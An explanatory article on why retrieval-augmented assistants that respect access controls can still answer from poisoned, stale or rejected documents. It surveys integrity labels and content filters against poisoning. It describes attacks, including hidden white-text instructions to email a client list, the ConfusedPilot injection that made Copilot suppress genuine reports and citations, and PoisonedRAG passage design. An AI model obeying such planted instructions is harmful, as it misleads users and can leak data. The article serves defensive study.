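# Trust failures in retrieval-augmented assistants that respect access controls

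## How an assistant can respect permissions and still rely on a bad document

A retrieval-augmented assistant is a language model that answers questions using documents that a search step has added to its prompt, the text it receives as input. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the method in 2020. Without retrieval, a model can draw only on its training data, which lacks recent events and private material such as a company's contracts or staff handbook. Retrieval supplies that material without retraining, and *Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as the de facto standard for user-facing applications.

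Organisations use access control, the rules that decide which user may read or write which document, to stop an assistant connected to internal files from giving away secrets. If a sales trainee may not open the salary spreadsheet, the assistant must not read it out to the trainee. But an assistant can follow all these rules and still answer from a forged document, an outdated page or a file that a quality check had already rejected. Such an answer is a trust failure, meaning that it relies on a document the user had permission to read but the assistant should not have relied on. Source trust is how far the assistant should rely on a document for a given question at a given time, regardless of who may read it.

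### From stored file to cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system imports files from wherever the organisation keeps them, such as shared drives, wikis, ticket queues and PDF archives. Some systems reject damaged files at this point. The system then splits each file into passages, because a whole handbook is too long and too varied to match against one short question.

*When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that splitting a document into passages loses the coherence of the larger text. This can make an outdated document look trustworthy. For example, a notice that a policy lapsed in March may be on the title page, while the rule itself is in a passage from page four. Unless the system copies the notice onto every passage, the rule will still appear to be in force.

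Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a user asks something, the same model turns the question into a vector $q$. The search step then scores every passage vector $d$, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two,

$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert},$$

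and keeps the $k$ passages with the highest scores. There are variations. Some pipelines first use keyword matching to collect a hundred or more candidates and then narrow them down by embedding. Others add a re-ranker, a second model that compares each candidate with the question and reorders the list. All of these scores measure relevance.

The permission check comes either just before this search or just after it. The system pastes the permitted passages into the prompt with the question and, usually, an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. The model then writes a few sentences, which the user sees with links to the source documents.

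### Checking permission before or after the search

The developers of OpenFGA, an open-source permission service, describe filtering after the search as the most common approach. The pipeline searches the whole store, checks each candidate with the permission service, drops the forbidden ones and passes the rest to the model. In their example, a search returns three documents for a user named Carl, who may view only one, so the model receives only that one. A system can instead filter before the search by looking up which documents the user may read and searching only those. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026), a practitioner's essay, favours this order as part of a wider argument that permission decisions should stay deterministic and outside the language model.

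A much-quoted figure supports checking permissions before searching. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval-augmented systems, reports that fetching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of base queries. The figure comes from Rohith Namboothiri's 2026 study, *Authorization-First Retrieval*. The survey's appendix notes that it counts unauthorised passages retrieved by the search step, so it is not the share of answers that leaked a secret, though it is easy to read it that way. For unauthorised material in the answers themselves, found by keyword matching, the survey lists lower rates of 41.3% and 29.5%. All of these rates fell to zero under Namboothiri's method. In a separate survey, Namboothiri defines authorisation-first retrieval as a rule that permissions must determine which documents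 the search may consider in the first place.

A filter that runs after the search can still keep forbidden text away from the model. In a test reported in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), forbidden items appeared in the assembled context for 82,266 of 100,000 prompts without permission scoping, and for none with scoping, whether it was applied before or after the search. This is consistent with Namboothiri's result because the two studies count at different points in the pipeline. A late filter lets the search access forbidden text, which then exists in memory and perhaps in logs, and only the filter keeps that text from reaching the model.

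Late filtering can also leave the assistant with few or no passages to use. In *CHSR-RRF* (2026), an experiment with school materials, the researchers restricted results to the right part of the curriculum, which works the same way as restricting them to permitted files. When they filtered after the search, every retrieval score fell to zero. When they applied the same restriction before the search, the system kept a usable ranking (0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They explain that about 76% of the unfiltered results were out of scope, so filtering left little or nothing. That can't fully explain the zeros, since 24% of eight results is still about two passages, but it makes sense that removing so many results would lower the scores. In the *Audience-Bound* test, by contrast, late filtering didn't reduce recall at all, because the search fetched 20 candidates and only eight distractors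 could take up those places.

Permission checks also depend on correct labels. Liu and colleagues tested a system after removing some permission labels. When the system admitted unlabelled documents, 12.5% of the documents it should have denied got through, but none did when it refused unlabelled documents. These engineering problems can be solved, and we can reasonably assume that a careful team has solved them.

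### Four readable documents and one right answer

Assume, then, that the permission check works perfectly. The following example is invented.

A customer service employee asks the company's assistant, "What is the refund period?" The document store holds four relevant files, and the employee has permission to read all of them.

| Document (invented) | Refund period in it | Who wrote the figure | Result of import check | In force today |
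|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 30 days | Policy team | Passed | Yes |
| Superseded policy | 60 days | Policy team | Passed | No, replaced in March |
| Altered copy | 180 days | A colleague in sales | Passed | No, and it never was |
| Rejected draft | 80 days | Scanning error | Failed | No, and it never was |

The colleague changed the figure on purpose, hoping that customer service would approve refunds for the colleague's own clients. The draft is a scan of the current policy, and the scanning software misread a 3 as an 8. The import check detected the error and marked the file as rejected, but nobody removed its passages from the search index.

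A permission filter has no effect here. Let $D$ be the set of all documents and $A$ the set the employee may read. Filtering before the search returns the top $k$ of $D\cap A$, and filtering after it returns the top $k$ of $D$, minus anything outside $A$. When every relevant document is in $A$, both methods return the same refund documents in the same order, ranked only by relevance.

Ranking by relevance does not necessarily put the right document first, because the cosine formula contains no term for date, author or the outcome of a check. All four texts are about refund periods, so all four score high, and small differences in wording determine their order. The current policy might open with a clause about reimbursement "subject to section 4". The superseded version might have had the plainer title "Refund period", which matches the question almost word for word. The draft shares nearly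 every word with the current policy, so a stray line break could move it one place up or down. The colleague's copy could simply begin, "The refund period is 180 days", which resembles the question people will ask and takes no technical skill to write.

Some evidence suggests that search can strongly favor low-quality documents. For *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), researchers built a test corpus in which 60% of the documents were high quality and 20% were low quality. Of the documents that search returned, 6% were high quality and 73% were low quality. The researchers attribute this to simple, confident language, which is closer to the wording of questions than careful language is. The same preference appeared with other mixes of documents. The gap may well be smaller in a company's files, but search would probably still favor a bluntly worded forgery over a hedged official policy.

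Suppose the altered copy comes first. The assistant replies that the refund period is 180 days and links to the file. The employee, who has permission to open it, clicks the link and finds "180 days" in the first line. The answer is faithful, meaning that the retrieved documents support its claims, whether or not those claims are true. An evaluator scoring the assistant on faithfulness and leaked secrets would give it full marks on both. The citation may even make matters worse, because the employee has now checked the source and is more confident in the answer.

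With a larger $k$, the model might receive all four passages, each with a different number. It could then detect the conflict, but it would have little basis for resolving it if the passages came without dates or authors. One also can't count on the model to treat retrieved text with caution. Wang and colleagues cite benchmark results in which language models relied heavily on retrieved text whether or not it was correct, and they observe that most retrieval methods assume the outside source is reliable.

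Strict permissions can even cause the error. If the current policy were in a folder that customer service couldn't open, a working permission check would remove the one correct document and leave the other three.

### Three kinds of bad document

The wrong documents in the example went bad in different ways, and the differences matter for anyone trying to stop them.

The colleague's copy is a poisoned document, which means someone wrote or altered it to make the assistant give a wrong answer. The definition requires intent. If the colleague had typed 180 by accident, the employee would have received the same wrong answer, but there would be no adversary who might study the company's defences and try again with different wording.

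The superseded policy is a stale document, meaning one that is genuine and was once correct but no longer applies. Its author was authorized to write it, and nobody tampered with it. Even a close inspection of the file alone might not reveal a problem, because the change happened outside the file.

The scanned draft is a failed-validation document, one that failed a review or import check, or was later retracted, but that search can still return. The organisation has already recorded the failure in an import log, but the search step never checks that log. Retracted research poses the same problem on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues point to fraudulent publications in PubMed, the main database of medical literature, and a paper that a journal has withdrawn can remain in any index that copied it earlier.

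### Questions that a permission check leaves open

Researchers already treat permission and reliability as separate subjects. *Protection Is Not One Event* sorts 118 papers by what their experiments mainly measured. In 26, this was whether the system withheld forbidden documents, and in 47, it was whether the system resisted manipulation or credited its sources correctly. Liu and colleagues point out that zero unauthorised retrieval does not show what happens when the user *is* authorised. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise treats access control as a separate layer, concerned with "who can access retrieved knowledge and what can be inferred from it".

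A permission check takes two inputs, a user and a document. Whether to rely on the document depends on other things.

Access control can help establish who could have written a document, because it covers writing as well as reading. If only the policy team can save files in the policy folder, a forger must put the copy somewhere else. Ammann and colleagues list access limits among the defences against corrupted knowledge. But most employees can write somewhere that the assistant searches, and the ConfusedPilot attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant exploited that kind of ordinary write access. Attackers may not even need an account. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes an adversary who only controls outside content that a system may later retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket.

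Permission to write a document doesn't make someone an authority on its subject. A colleague in sales may be the company's best source on what a particular client ordered last year but have no authority to set the refund period. A single trust score for each author or department would therefore mislead on one of these questions.

The system can tell whether a document passed its checks only if someone recorded the result and kept that record attached to the passages. The policy team wrote the draft, which covered the right subject and had only one wrong character, so knowing who wrote it would not have helped anyone.

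Finally, whether a document still applies depends on the question as well as the date. If a customer bought a jacket in February, and the old terms cover purchases made before the March change, the superseded policy is the correct source. Deleting every old version would keep the assistant from applying old terms to new purchases, but it would also remove the terms it needs for earlier ones.

These conditions can fail separately. The old policy came from the right team and passed its checks, but it was out of date. The altered copy passed the import check because that check tested only for damage, and the file was undamaged. A company that fixes one of these gaps should still expect trust failures from the others.

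### False statements and hidden instructions

Some bad documents contain commands as well as false facts. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which outside content contains malicious instructions and the application itself later adds that content to the prompt. For example, the colleague's copy could also contain a line in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to ignore every other refund document and email the client list to a private address. A human reader wouldn't see the line, but the model would receive it as ordinary text and might act on it.

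Permission checks do not stop planted instructions either. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, gives the example of a document with a low security classification. The attacker needs no special privileges and the user is allowed to read the file, but the instructions planted in it can still lead the model into operations that nobody authorised. Ammann and colleagues count indirect prompt injection and knowledge corruption as two separate risks, and consider prompt injection especially serious when the model can take actions such as calling other programs.

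The distinction matters because a defense against hidden instructions does not stop an assistant from repeating false statements. A model that never obeyed commands in retrieved documents would ignore the white text and send no email. It would still tell the employee that the refund period is 180 days, because that is an ordinary factual statement in a company document, the kind the assistant is meant to repeat. The stale policy and the rejected draft contain no commands, so the model would be as likely as before to answer 60 or 80.

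Real attacks can mix the two. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an injection that arrives in a poisoned document, hidden with unusual Unicode characters, and triggers a tool with too many privileges. A scan for suspicious commands has a fair chance of catching such a file. But if the colleague deletes the white text, the copy passes the scan and still contains the 180-day figure.

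## The view that trust should be a label the system enforces

Security researchers who study information flow would blame the refund mistake on a missing rule. The company restricts who may read a file, which protects secrets, but not which files an answer may be based on. They think every document needs an integrity label, which records how far its data may be relied on and which the system stores separately from the text. Ordinary software then blocks any use the label doesn't allow, without involving the language model in the decision.

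### Why a rule about reading is not enough

Kenneth Biba made this argument in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. One of its examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs use the database, so everyone should be able to read it, but military logistics also depends on it in an emergency, so almost nobody should be able to change it. A single secrecy level cannot express both requirements, so the report gives users, programs and files a second level, for integrity. A file's integrity level reflects the damage that sabotage would do, just as its secrecy level reflects the damage that disclosure would do.

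The Biba model reverses the military secrecy rule, which lets a program read files at or below its own level and write to files at or above it, so that secrets can only move up. Under the model's strict integrity rule, a program may read only files at or above its own integrity level and write only to files at or below it, so forgeries can only move down.

A softer version in the same report, the low-water mark, is closer to what assistants need. A program may read anything, but its own level then drops to that of the least trustworthy file it has read:

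$$I'(s)=\min\{I(s),\,I(o)\}$$

Here $s$ is the program, $o$ is the file it has just read and $I$ is the integrity level. From then on the program may change only files at or below its new level. MITRE's report proves that under this rule, however many programs pass information along, the last file in the chain never has a higher integrity level than the first.

The report also acknowledges that the rule has "rather disagreeable behavior". A program that reads one bad file can lose the right to change files it needs, and only a restart restores it. In a variant that also lowers the levels of files, careless programs would eventually bring everything down to the lowest level. This variant makes bad changes visible but doesn't prevent them.

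The 1977 report defines integrity as keeping to a standard, without claiming that the standard is good. It also divides integrity into compartments by subject, such as logistics or budget control. In the refund case, compartments would let a company trust the sales team about client orders but not about refunds, which a plain trusted-or-untrusted label can't express.

### The confused deputy

Researchers often explain the danger with a story from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler with permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed it, and the billing records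 were lost.

Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and no way to keep them apart. Checking file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and users sometimes had good reasons to write there. Hardy proposed using capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would use its own token for the statistics and the user's token for the debugging output. A user without a token for the billing file could not direct output to it.

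The comparison with the refund case is looser than the name suggests. The colleague in sales borrowed the assistant's credibility rather than a file permission, since the employee was allowed to read the altered copy and the colleague was allowed to save it. Staff take the assistant's answers as the company's position, which the colleague has no authority to set. Access lists don't record this kind of authority, so advocates of labels want a second rule.

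### A false report in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested the problem on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial product that answered questions from files in Microsoft's SharePoint document store. Their attacker is an employee who can share a document but has no access to the victim's other files. In their fictional company, a sales manager named Alice reports that jacket sales are rising in three regions. Eve, who works under Alice and wants the company to pull out, shares a rival report in which sales are falling. Bob, the sales director, then asks Copilot about jacket sales.

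Eve's false report failed on its own because Copilot gave Bob both accounts with a link to each, which the researchers reasonably assume would have made him suspicious. Eve then added a sentence telling Copilot to use this report and disregard the others. Copilot gave only the false figures and never mentioned Alice's report, whether the sentence was at the start, middle or end of the file. A further instruction made Copilot leave out the citation, so Bob could no longer see who had written the report. When Eve also marked the material as confidential, Copilot refused to discuss the subject, and Bob lost access to the genuine figures as well.

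These effects were delayed because Copilot searched a stored index that it refreshed from time to time. The researchers loaded 100 to 500 genuine documents on the topic and added malicious ones equal to 1% or 10% of that number. When they tried each attack on its own, Copilot's answers changed after 74 to 712 seconds, and larger collections generally took longer. After Eve deleted a malicious document, it continued to affect answers for about 42 seconds. If she removed the false text but left the file in place, the effect lasted about 74 seconds. These timings don't show how often the attack would succeed across many differently worded questions. They also describe the product as it was in 2024, and Microsoft may well have changed it since.

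Even forty-two seconds could cause lasting harm, because Bob might save the answer in a memo of his own. Copilot would then index the memo and return the false figures under a director's name, even after Eve's report was deleted.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues trace the suppression to the prompt, which joins instructions and retrieved text in one string with no clear boundary between them. They point out that banning instructions from documents would make the assistant less useful, because a user may want it to follow a tutorial. They suggest scanning documents for suspicious instructions and using information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go, but they knew of no working version inside a language model. Most later designs leave the model unchanged and put the tracking in the software around it.

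### How labels combine

In these designs every piece of data has a pair of labels $(c,i)$, where $c$ is its confidentiality and $i$ its integrity. The simplest version has two values for each, public or secret and trusted or untrusted, which makes four possible pairs. The pairs form a product lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a definite combination. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, write the combination rule as

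$$(c_1,i_1)\sqcup(c_2,i_2)=(c_1\sqcup c_2,\;i_1\sqcap i_2).$$

On the right, $\sqcup$ takes the more secret of the two values and $\sqcap$ takes the less trusted. If an assistant combines a secret, trusted contract with a public, untrusted web page, the result is secret and untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order of the integrity values so that one operation handles both halves of the label, but the results are the same.

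Costa and colleagues at Microsoft also describe a richer version, in which the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data and the integrity label is the set of people who could have written it. Suppose the policy team and customer service may read the current refund policy, which only the policy team can edit, while sales and customer service may read the altered copy, which only sales can edit. Any text based on both may be read only by people on both reading lists, in this case customer service. Its possible writers are the people on either writing list, in this case the policy team and sales.

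Whatever the model writes receives the combined label of everything in its prompt, because the system cannot tell exactly which passage influenced which word. In Girrens and Wang's example, a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. Without this rule, an attacker could make a false statement appear trusted by getting the assistant to rephrase it. The rule would also work for Bob's memo, provided the label stayed with the text when Bob pasted it into a new file.

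The system checks the label whenever data is about to go somewhere. Data from a source $s$ may flow to a destination $d$ only if

$$C(s)\sqsubseteq C(d)\quad\text{and}\quad I(d)\sqsubseteq I(s).$$

Data can be sent to a destination only if the destination is cleared for the data's level of secrecy and the data is at least as trustworthy as the destination requires. A tool that sends money might require trusted input, while a spelling checker could accept any input.

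Since combining can only lower integrity, a usable system also needs endorsement, a deliberate decision to raise it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, make endorsement an explicit step in the program, so an auditor can find every place it happens. They give a computer-checked proof that raising integrity this way cannot weaken the protection of secrets. In their example, an assistant sorts an untrusted email into one of a few fixed categories and uses the category as the subject line of its reply. With $n$ categories, the sender can influence at most $\log_2 n$ bits of the subject line and cannot put new text into it.

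### The refund question with labels attached

Suppose the company labels files by who can edit them. Files in the policy folder are trusted because only the policy team can save there, while files in shared folders are untrusted. Suppose also that the policy team saved the scanned draft in the policy folder with the originals. The employee is allowed to read all four files, so confidentiality isn't an issue.

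| Document (invented) | Refund period in it | Label from editing rights | Label if the import check also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 30 days | Trusted | Trusted |
| Superseded policy | 60 days | Trusted | Trusted |
| Altered copy | 180 days | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Rejected draft | 80 days | Trusted | Untrusted |

If all four passages enter the prompt, the system labels the answer untrusted, even if the model correctly chooses 30 days. The company could instead require trusted sources for any question about refund terms. The system would then drop the altered copy before it reached the model, and the colleague's attack would fail however well its wording matched the question. This improves on relevance ranking and doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

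But the assistant can still answer "60 days" or "80 days". The system excludes the draft only if a failed import check can lower a file's label. The superseded policy keeps its label because the right team wrote it. Excluding it requires a rule that checks whether a policy is current, which belongs to a separate view of trust.

Endorsing only values from a small set doesn't help much here either. Suppose the system extracts a number from the untrusted text and endorses it only if it is 30, 60, 80 or 180. The colleague can then influence only two bits, but that is enough to select 180. A short list of permitted values keeps out smuggled commands and invented text, but it doesn't protect against a harmful value that is on the list.

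Automatic endorsement could make things worse. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might mark a document as trusted after it passes a detector for hidden instructions, though they warn that relying on such detectors would weaken the guarantees. The altered copy passes such a scan once the white text is gone, so the company's own system would mark the 180-day figure as trusted.

Much therefore depends on who assigns the labels, and a simple split between inside and outside would have missed Eve. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, assume that a system's users and the information they maintain are trustworthy. That is sensible against a malicious web page, but it would mean trusting both Alice's and Eve's reports. To separate them, a company has to record who may write with authority on which subject, much like the compartments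 of 1977, and keep reliable records of who wrote what.

### An answer is not treated as an action

Labels work best against planted text that makes an assistant do something. Costa and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks in which planted text is meant to divert the assistant. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected assistant running GPT-4o, now an old model, and none succeeded with label checks in place. A newer model would probably resist more attacks unaided, but the check works even when the model is fooled, because separate software refuses the forbidden call.

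Two choices in the test make that result look better. The researchers labelled as untrusted every data field that any attack in the benchmark targeted, so the labels were correct by construction, which no company can count on. They also reviewed the attacks that the benchmark's scorer had marked as successful and excluded some. In some of the excluded attacks, the system had blocked the call. In others, the planted text told the assistant to recommend a place as gorgeous and worth a visit, which it could do without calling any tool or leaking any secret. The researchers acknowledge that their system doesn't protect against this second kind of attack.

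The 180-day answer is one such case. It calls no tool and reveals nothing that the employee is not allowed to see. A rule about tools would also fail to stop the suppression of Alice's report, which changed only the wording of the reply. Wu and colleagues concede a similar limit in their own design, where the component that plans each step never sees untrusted data. An attacker cannot change the plan but may still influence the data that the system processes.

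The disagreement is about whether a reply counts as a consequential act. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential by default, although they note that a system can check them too. This default makes sense for an assistant that sends emails and moves money, because a person reads the reply before anything else happens. In the refund case, that person is the employee, who trusts the answer and approves a refund five months after the sale. The labels don't cover this harmful act because a human performs it.

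If the system labels replies too, one untrusted passage makes the whole answer untrusted, so warnings quickly become common. If one passage in ten came from a folder that anyone can edit, and each answer drew on ten passages chosen independently, the share of answers labeled untrusted would be $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Real passages cluster by folder, so the true share could be much lower or higher. Still, employees who see the same warning on most answers, including most of the correct ones, will probably stop reading it. This is the old complaint that everything sinks to the lowest level, and making bad changes "apparent" doesn't help if nearly everything is labeled untrusted.

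### Showing the label, or requiring approval first

Defenders of labels can reply, as Costa and colleagues note, that the interface can show the low-integrity label to the user or the system can block the text. Girrens and Wang build the second option into their design. Their system sets a requirement for the user's screen, as it does for other destinations, and replaces any item that falls short with a redaction mark while showing the rest. With a strict enough setting, the employee would see a redaction mark instead of the 180.

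Showing the label is easier, and it works better the more information the label contains. The word "untrusted" under a whole answer gives the employee nothing to act on. The system could instead note beside the figure that it comes from a file that anyone in sales can edit and that the policy team has not approved. The employee could then open the policy folder. The set-of-writers label already holds most of this information, but to attach it to a single figure, the system has to trace the figure to its source passage. Costa and colleagues point to a method by Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and colleagues that finds the inputs that influenced a response and generates the response again from those alone, often with a less restrictive label. It is unclear whether people would heed such a note. The Copilot study assumed that Bob would grow suspicious on seeing two conflicting reports, but it included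 no real directors.

Requiring endorsement before the system answers is safer but can make it much less useful. In Girrens and Wang's tests, turning on the label checks cut the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks need outside data to guide an action. Garby and colleagues saw a similar drop when they reran CaMeL, an earlier system of this type, on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 66.7% of runs without its policy checks and 37.5% with them.

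Their own agent completed 75% of tasks with its checks always on, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Part of the difference seems to come from endorsement, which the agent can write into its plan before it reads any outside data. When the researchers removed that option, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. Each completion rate is based on only 16 tasks, run three times each, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The researchers also warn that too much endorsement could let attacks through.

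These drawbacks may not apply to an assistant that only answers questions. A banking task can require the assistant to read a bill and then pay it, so untrusted data has to reach a sensitive tool. Answering a refund question takes one page, and the policy team could endorse that page once instead of approving every answer drawn from it. Endorsement looks practical for the few hundred pages that set a company's terms, prices and safety rules. It is impractical for years of support tickets and meeting notes, which nobody will review and which are a large part of why companies want such an assistant. A reasonable arrangement would require endorsed sources for a short list of subjects and show the label for everything else.

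Even on that short list, someone has to withdraw endorsements as well as grant them. The policy team would have been right to endorse the 60-day page while it was in force, but the combination rule sets no expiry date for that endorsement.

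## The view that bad documents can be recognised from their text

Since nobody will review and label most of a company's files, another group of researchers builds content filters, which admit or block a document based on its text or its embedding. They expect that text written to fool both a search step and a language model will differ measurably from ordinary text.

### The attack that most filters target

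Much of this work responds to the attack described in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025). The attacker can add documents to a store but cannot read it or query the assistant's language model. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer to it. The search must then retrieve the poisoned passage for that question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues wrote a separate part of the passage for each condition, one resembling the question and the other making the false claim.

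Their comparisons on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, show that both parts matter. The search always found passages that only repeated the question, but the model then gave the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. Passages with only the false claim worked 69% of the time, because the search missed about half of them. Passages with both parts worked 97% of the time.

In the main experiment, Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each target question in stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and the assistant retrieved five passages per question. The attack success rate, the share of attacked questions on which the assistant gives the attacker's answer, ranged from 88% to 99% across three datasets and eight models, even when the attacker knew nothing about the search software. A large store gives little protection because a planted passage competes only with the few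 texts on the same subject. On Natural Questions, planted passages made up 96% of those retrieved. Retrieving 50 passages instead of five lowered the success rate, but it could still reach 41%.

This is an early result on models such as PaLM 2 and GPT-4, and later attacks need fewer planted passages. In tests reported in *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a single planted passage succeeded on 73% of Natural Questions items with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and on 39% with GPT-4o. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) lists several newer attacks designed to work with one passage, some of which present the false claim as a correction to older information. Attackers' targets have also become broader. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* finds that 31 of 64 attack papers pursue broad targets, such as all future questions on a topic, while only 2 of 56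 defence papers address such targets.

The colleague in sales planted one file, so filters that need several poisoned passages to compare will struggle with the refund case.

### Unusual wording and unusual relevance

The simplest filters measure perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts a text. For a passage $R$ with words $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the filter computes the average surprise per word,

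$$f(R)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(r_i\mid r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave each word after reading the words before it. (Perplexity proper is the exponential of $f$, which puts passages in the same order.) Garbled text scores high, and the filter blocks everything above a threshold.

A perplexity filter can catch strings that an algorithm has optimised character by character. It does badly against PoisonedRAG, because a language model wrote the false claims in fluent prose. Zou and colleagues found that any threshold strict enough to catch most of the poisoned texts also blocked a large share of the clean ones. In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) similarly found that, on Natural Questions, a perplexity filter missed 41% of the poisoned passages and blocked 70% of the clean ones.

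Cheng and colleagues' own filter is called RAGuard, a name it shares with a benchmark and an unrelated defence. It retrieves three times as many passages as the model needs, splits each in half and computes $f$ for both halves. It blocks a passage if the gap between the halves is unusually large in either direction, or if either half is unusually hard to predict. This suits poisoned passages assembled from two parts with different purposes. A further test blocks passages that are too similar to the question, since an attacker has to engineer that similarity.

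The filter measures 1,000 random passages from the store and sets each cut-off for what counts as unusual at the most extreme 2.5%. It has four cut-offs, because the gap can be extreme in two directions, so by design it could block up to 10% of good passages. In tests on five datasets, it caught 92% to 97% of the PoisonedRAG passages and wrongly blocked 1.9% to 9.9% of good documents.

The similarity test can't work quite as the paper describes. Any passage in the top 15 of several million will be closer to the question than almost all random passages, so a cut-off taken from random passages would block nearly everything the search returns. The low false-positive rates suggest that the researchers used some other cut-off. When Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt the filter, they set its thresholds using clean passages that a search had returned, which avoids the problem.

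Even with a sensible cut-off, the test penalises documents for closely matching a question, which good documents can do too. A help page headed with the exact question customers ask is supposed to match it. In the refund case, the filter might catch the colleague's blunt opening sentence, but it might also block an official page titled "What is the refund period?"

### Passages that resemble each other too closely

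When an attacker plants five passages for one question, the passages tend to be similar. *SeCon-RAG* (2025), a filter built on this observation, attributes the similarity to shared phrasing and templates. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) measured it on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.976 between poisoned passages and 0.309 between good ones.

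Zhou and colleagues' filter, TrustRAG, sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by embedding and looks for a group whose embeddings are suspiciously close together. It also compares the wording within each group to avoid discarding good passages grouped with a single bad one. In a second stage, the language model generates information about the question from its training, compares it with the remaining passages and discards whatever seems wrong.

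The first stage, grouping, works well against several planted passages but less well against one. On Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, grouping alone cut the attack success rate from 93% to 2% when two of the five retrieved passages were poisoned, but only from 73% to 50% when one was. Zhou and colleagues expected this, because they designed the first stage to leave a lone bad passage for the second. With both stages, the rate fell to 9%.

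The second stage relies on the model having learned something about the answer in training. That is reasonable for the benchmark, where the same model answered 70% of the questions correctly without retrieval, but not for facts like a private company's refund period, which no model will have learned. Benchmarks like this can also hide the harm from blocking good passages, because the model may answer correctly from memory after the filter has removed the evidence.

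*CamoDocs* (2026) tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a benchmark about invented events, which a model can answer only from the retrieved text. With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. Changing the grouping threshold did not solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues found that TrustRAG also blocked between 21% and 47% of good passages on three ordinary benchmarks when there was no attack. These results are worrying because a company's files are probably more like NeoQA than like general knowledge.

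Kim and colleagues' filter, RAGDefender, makes no extra calls to a language model. For questions that a single passage can answer, it works as follows:

1. It sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by similarity. Call the size of the smaller group $m$.
2. It picks the five most important terms across all the passages and counts how many passages contain at least three of them.
3. If no more than half of the passages do, it assumes that $m$ passages are bad. Otherwise it assumes that the larger group is bad.
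4. It removes that number of passages, choosing those that are most similar to one another.

RAGDefender performed very well in some tests where poisoned passages outnumbered good ones. With four poisoned passages for every good one, it cut the attack success rate from 89% to 2% on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it identified 94% of the poisoned passages in a similar test. It was less effective in some other systems. In the BlendedRAG retrieval design, with six poisoned passages for every good one, it cut the average attack success rate only from 90% to 62%.

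The rule relies on good passages differing from one another, which they often don't in a company archive. Suppose the search returns the four refund documents, and the colleague has written the altered copy in a distinctive style. The current policy, the superseded policy and the rejected draft share most of their wording, so they are grouped together and the forgery is left in a group of its own. All four documents contain terms such as "refund" and "days", so the rule classes the larger group as bad. It removes those three documents and leaves the model with only the 180-day forgery.

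This is a constructed case, and real searches would often return other passages that change the grouping. Kim and colleagues report that in tests on Natural Questions without an attack, the filter kept the correct passage 97% of the time. But their test sets pair one correct passage with several loosely related ones. Companies keep old versions, drafts and copies of the same page, and these can look more like a coordinated attack than a single forgery does.

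### Contradictions between passages

A filter can also compare the claims in different passages. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses a model trained to detect contradictions between two texts, then builds a graph in which each document is a point and a line joins any two that contradict each other. The filter searches for the largest set of documents with no lines between them. This assumes that good documents mostly agree with one another and contradict bad ones.

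The researchers simulated the effect of the contradiction model's mistakes. They assumed that it would wrongly report a conflict between two good documents 5% of the time and miss a real conflict between a good and a bad document 20% or 40% of the time. They also assumed that bad documents never contradict each other, which is the worst case for the defender. A missed conflict matters less when there are many good documents, because a bad document can join a set only if the model reports no conflict between it and any good document in that set.

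This method suits the forged refund policy better than grouping does, because it can respond to a single bad document. But the four refund documents give four different figures, so each contradicts the other three. The largest consistent set is therefore any one of the four documents, and the method needs something outside the texts, such as search rank, to choose among them.

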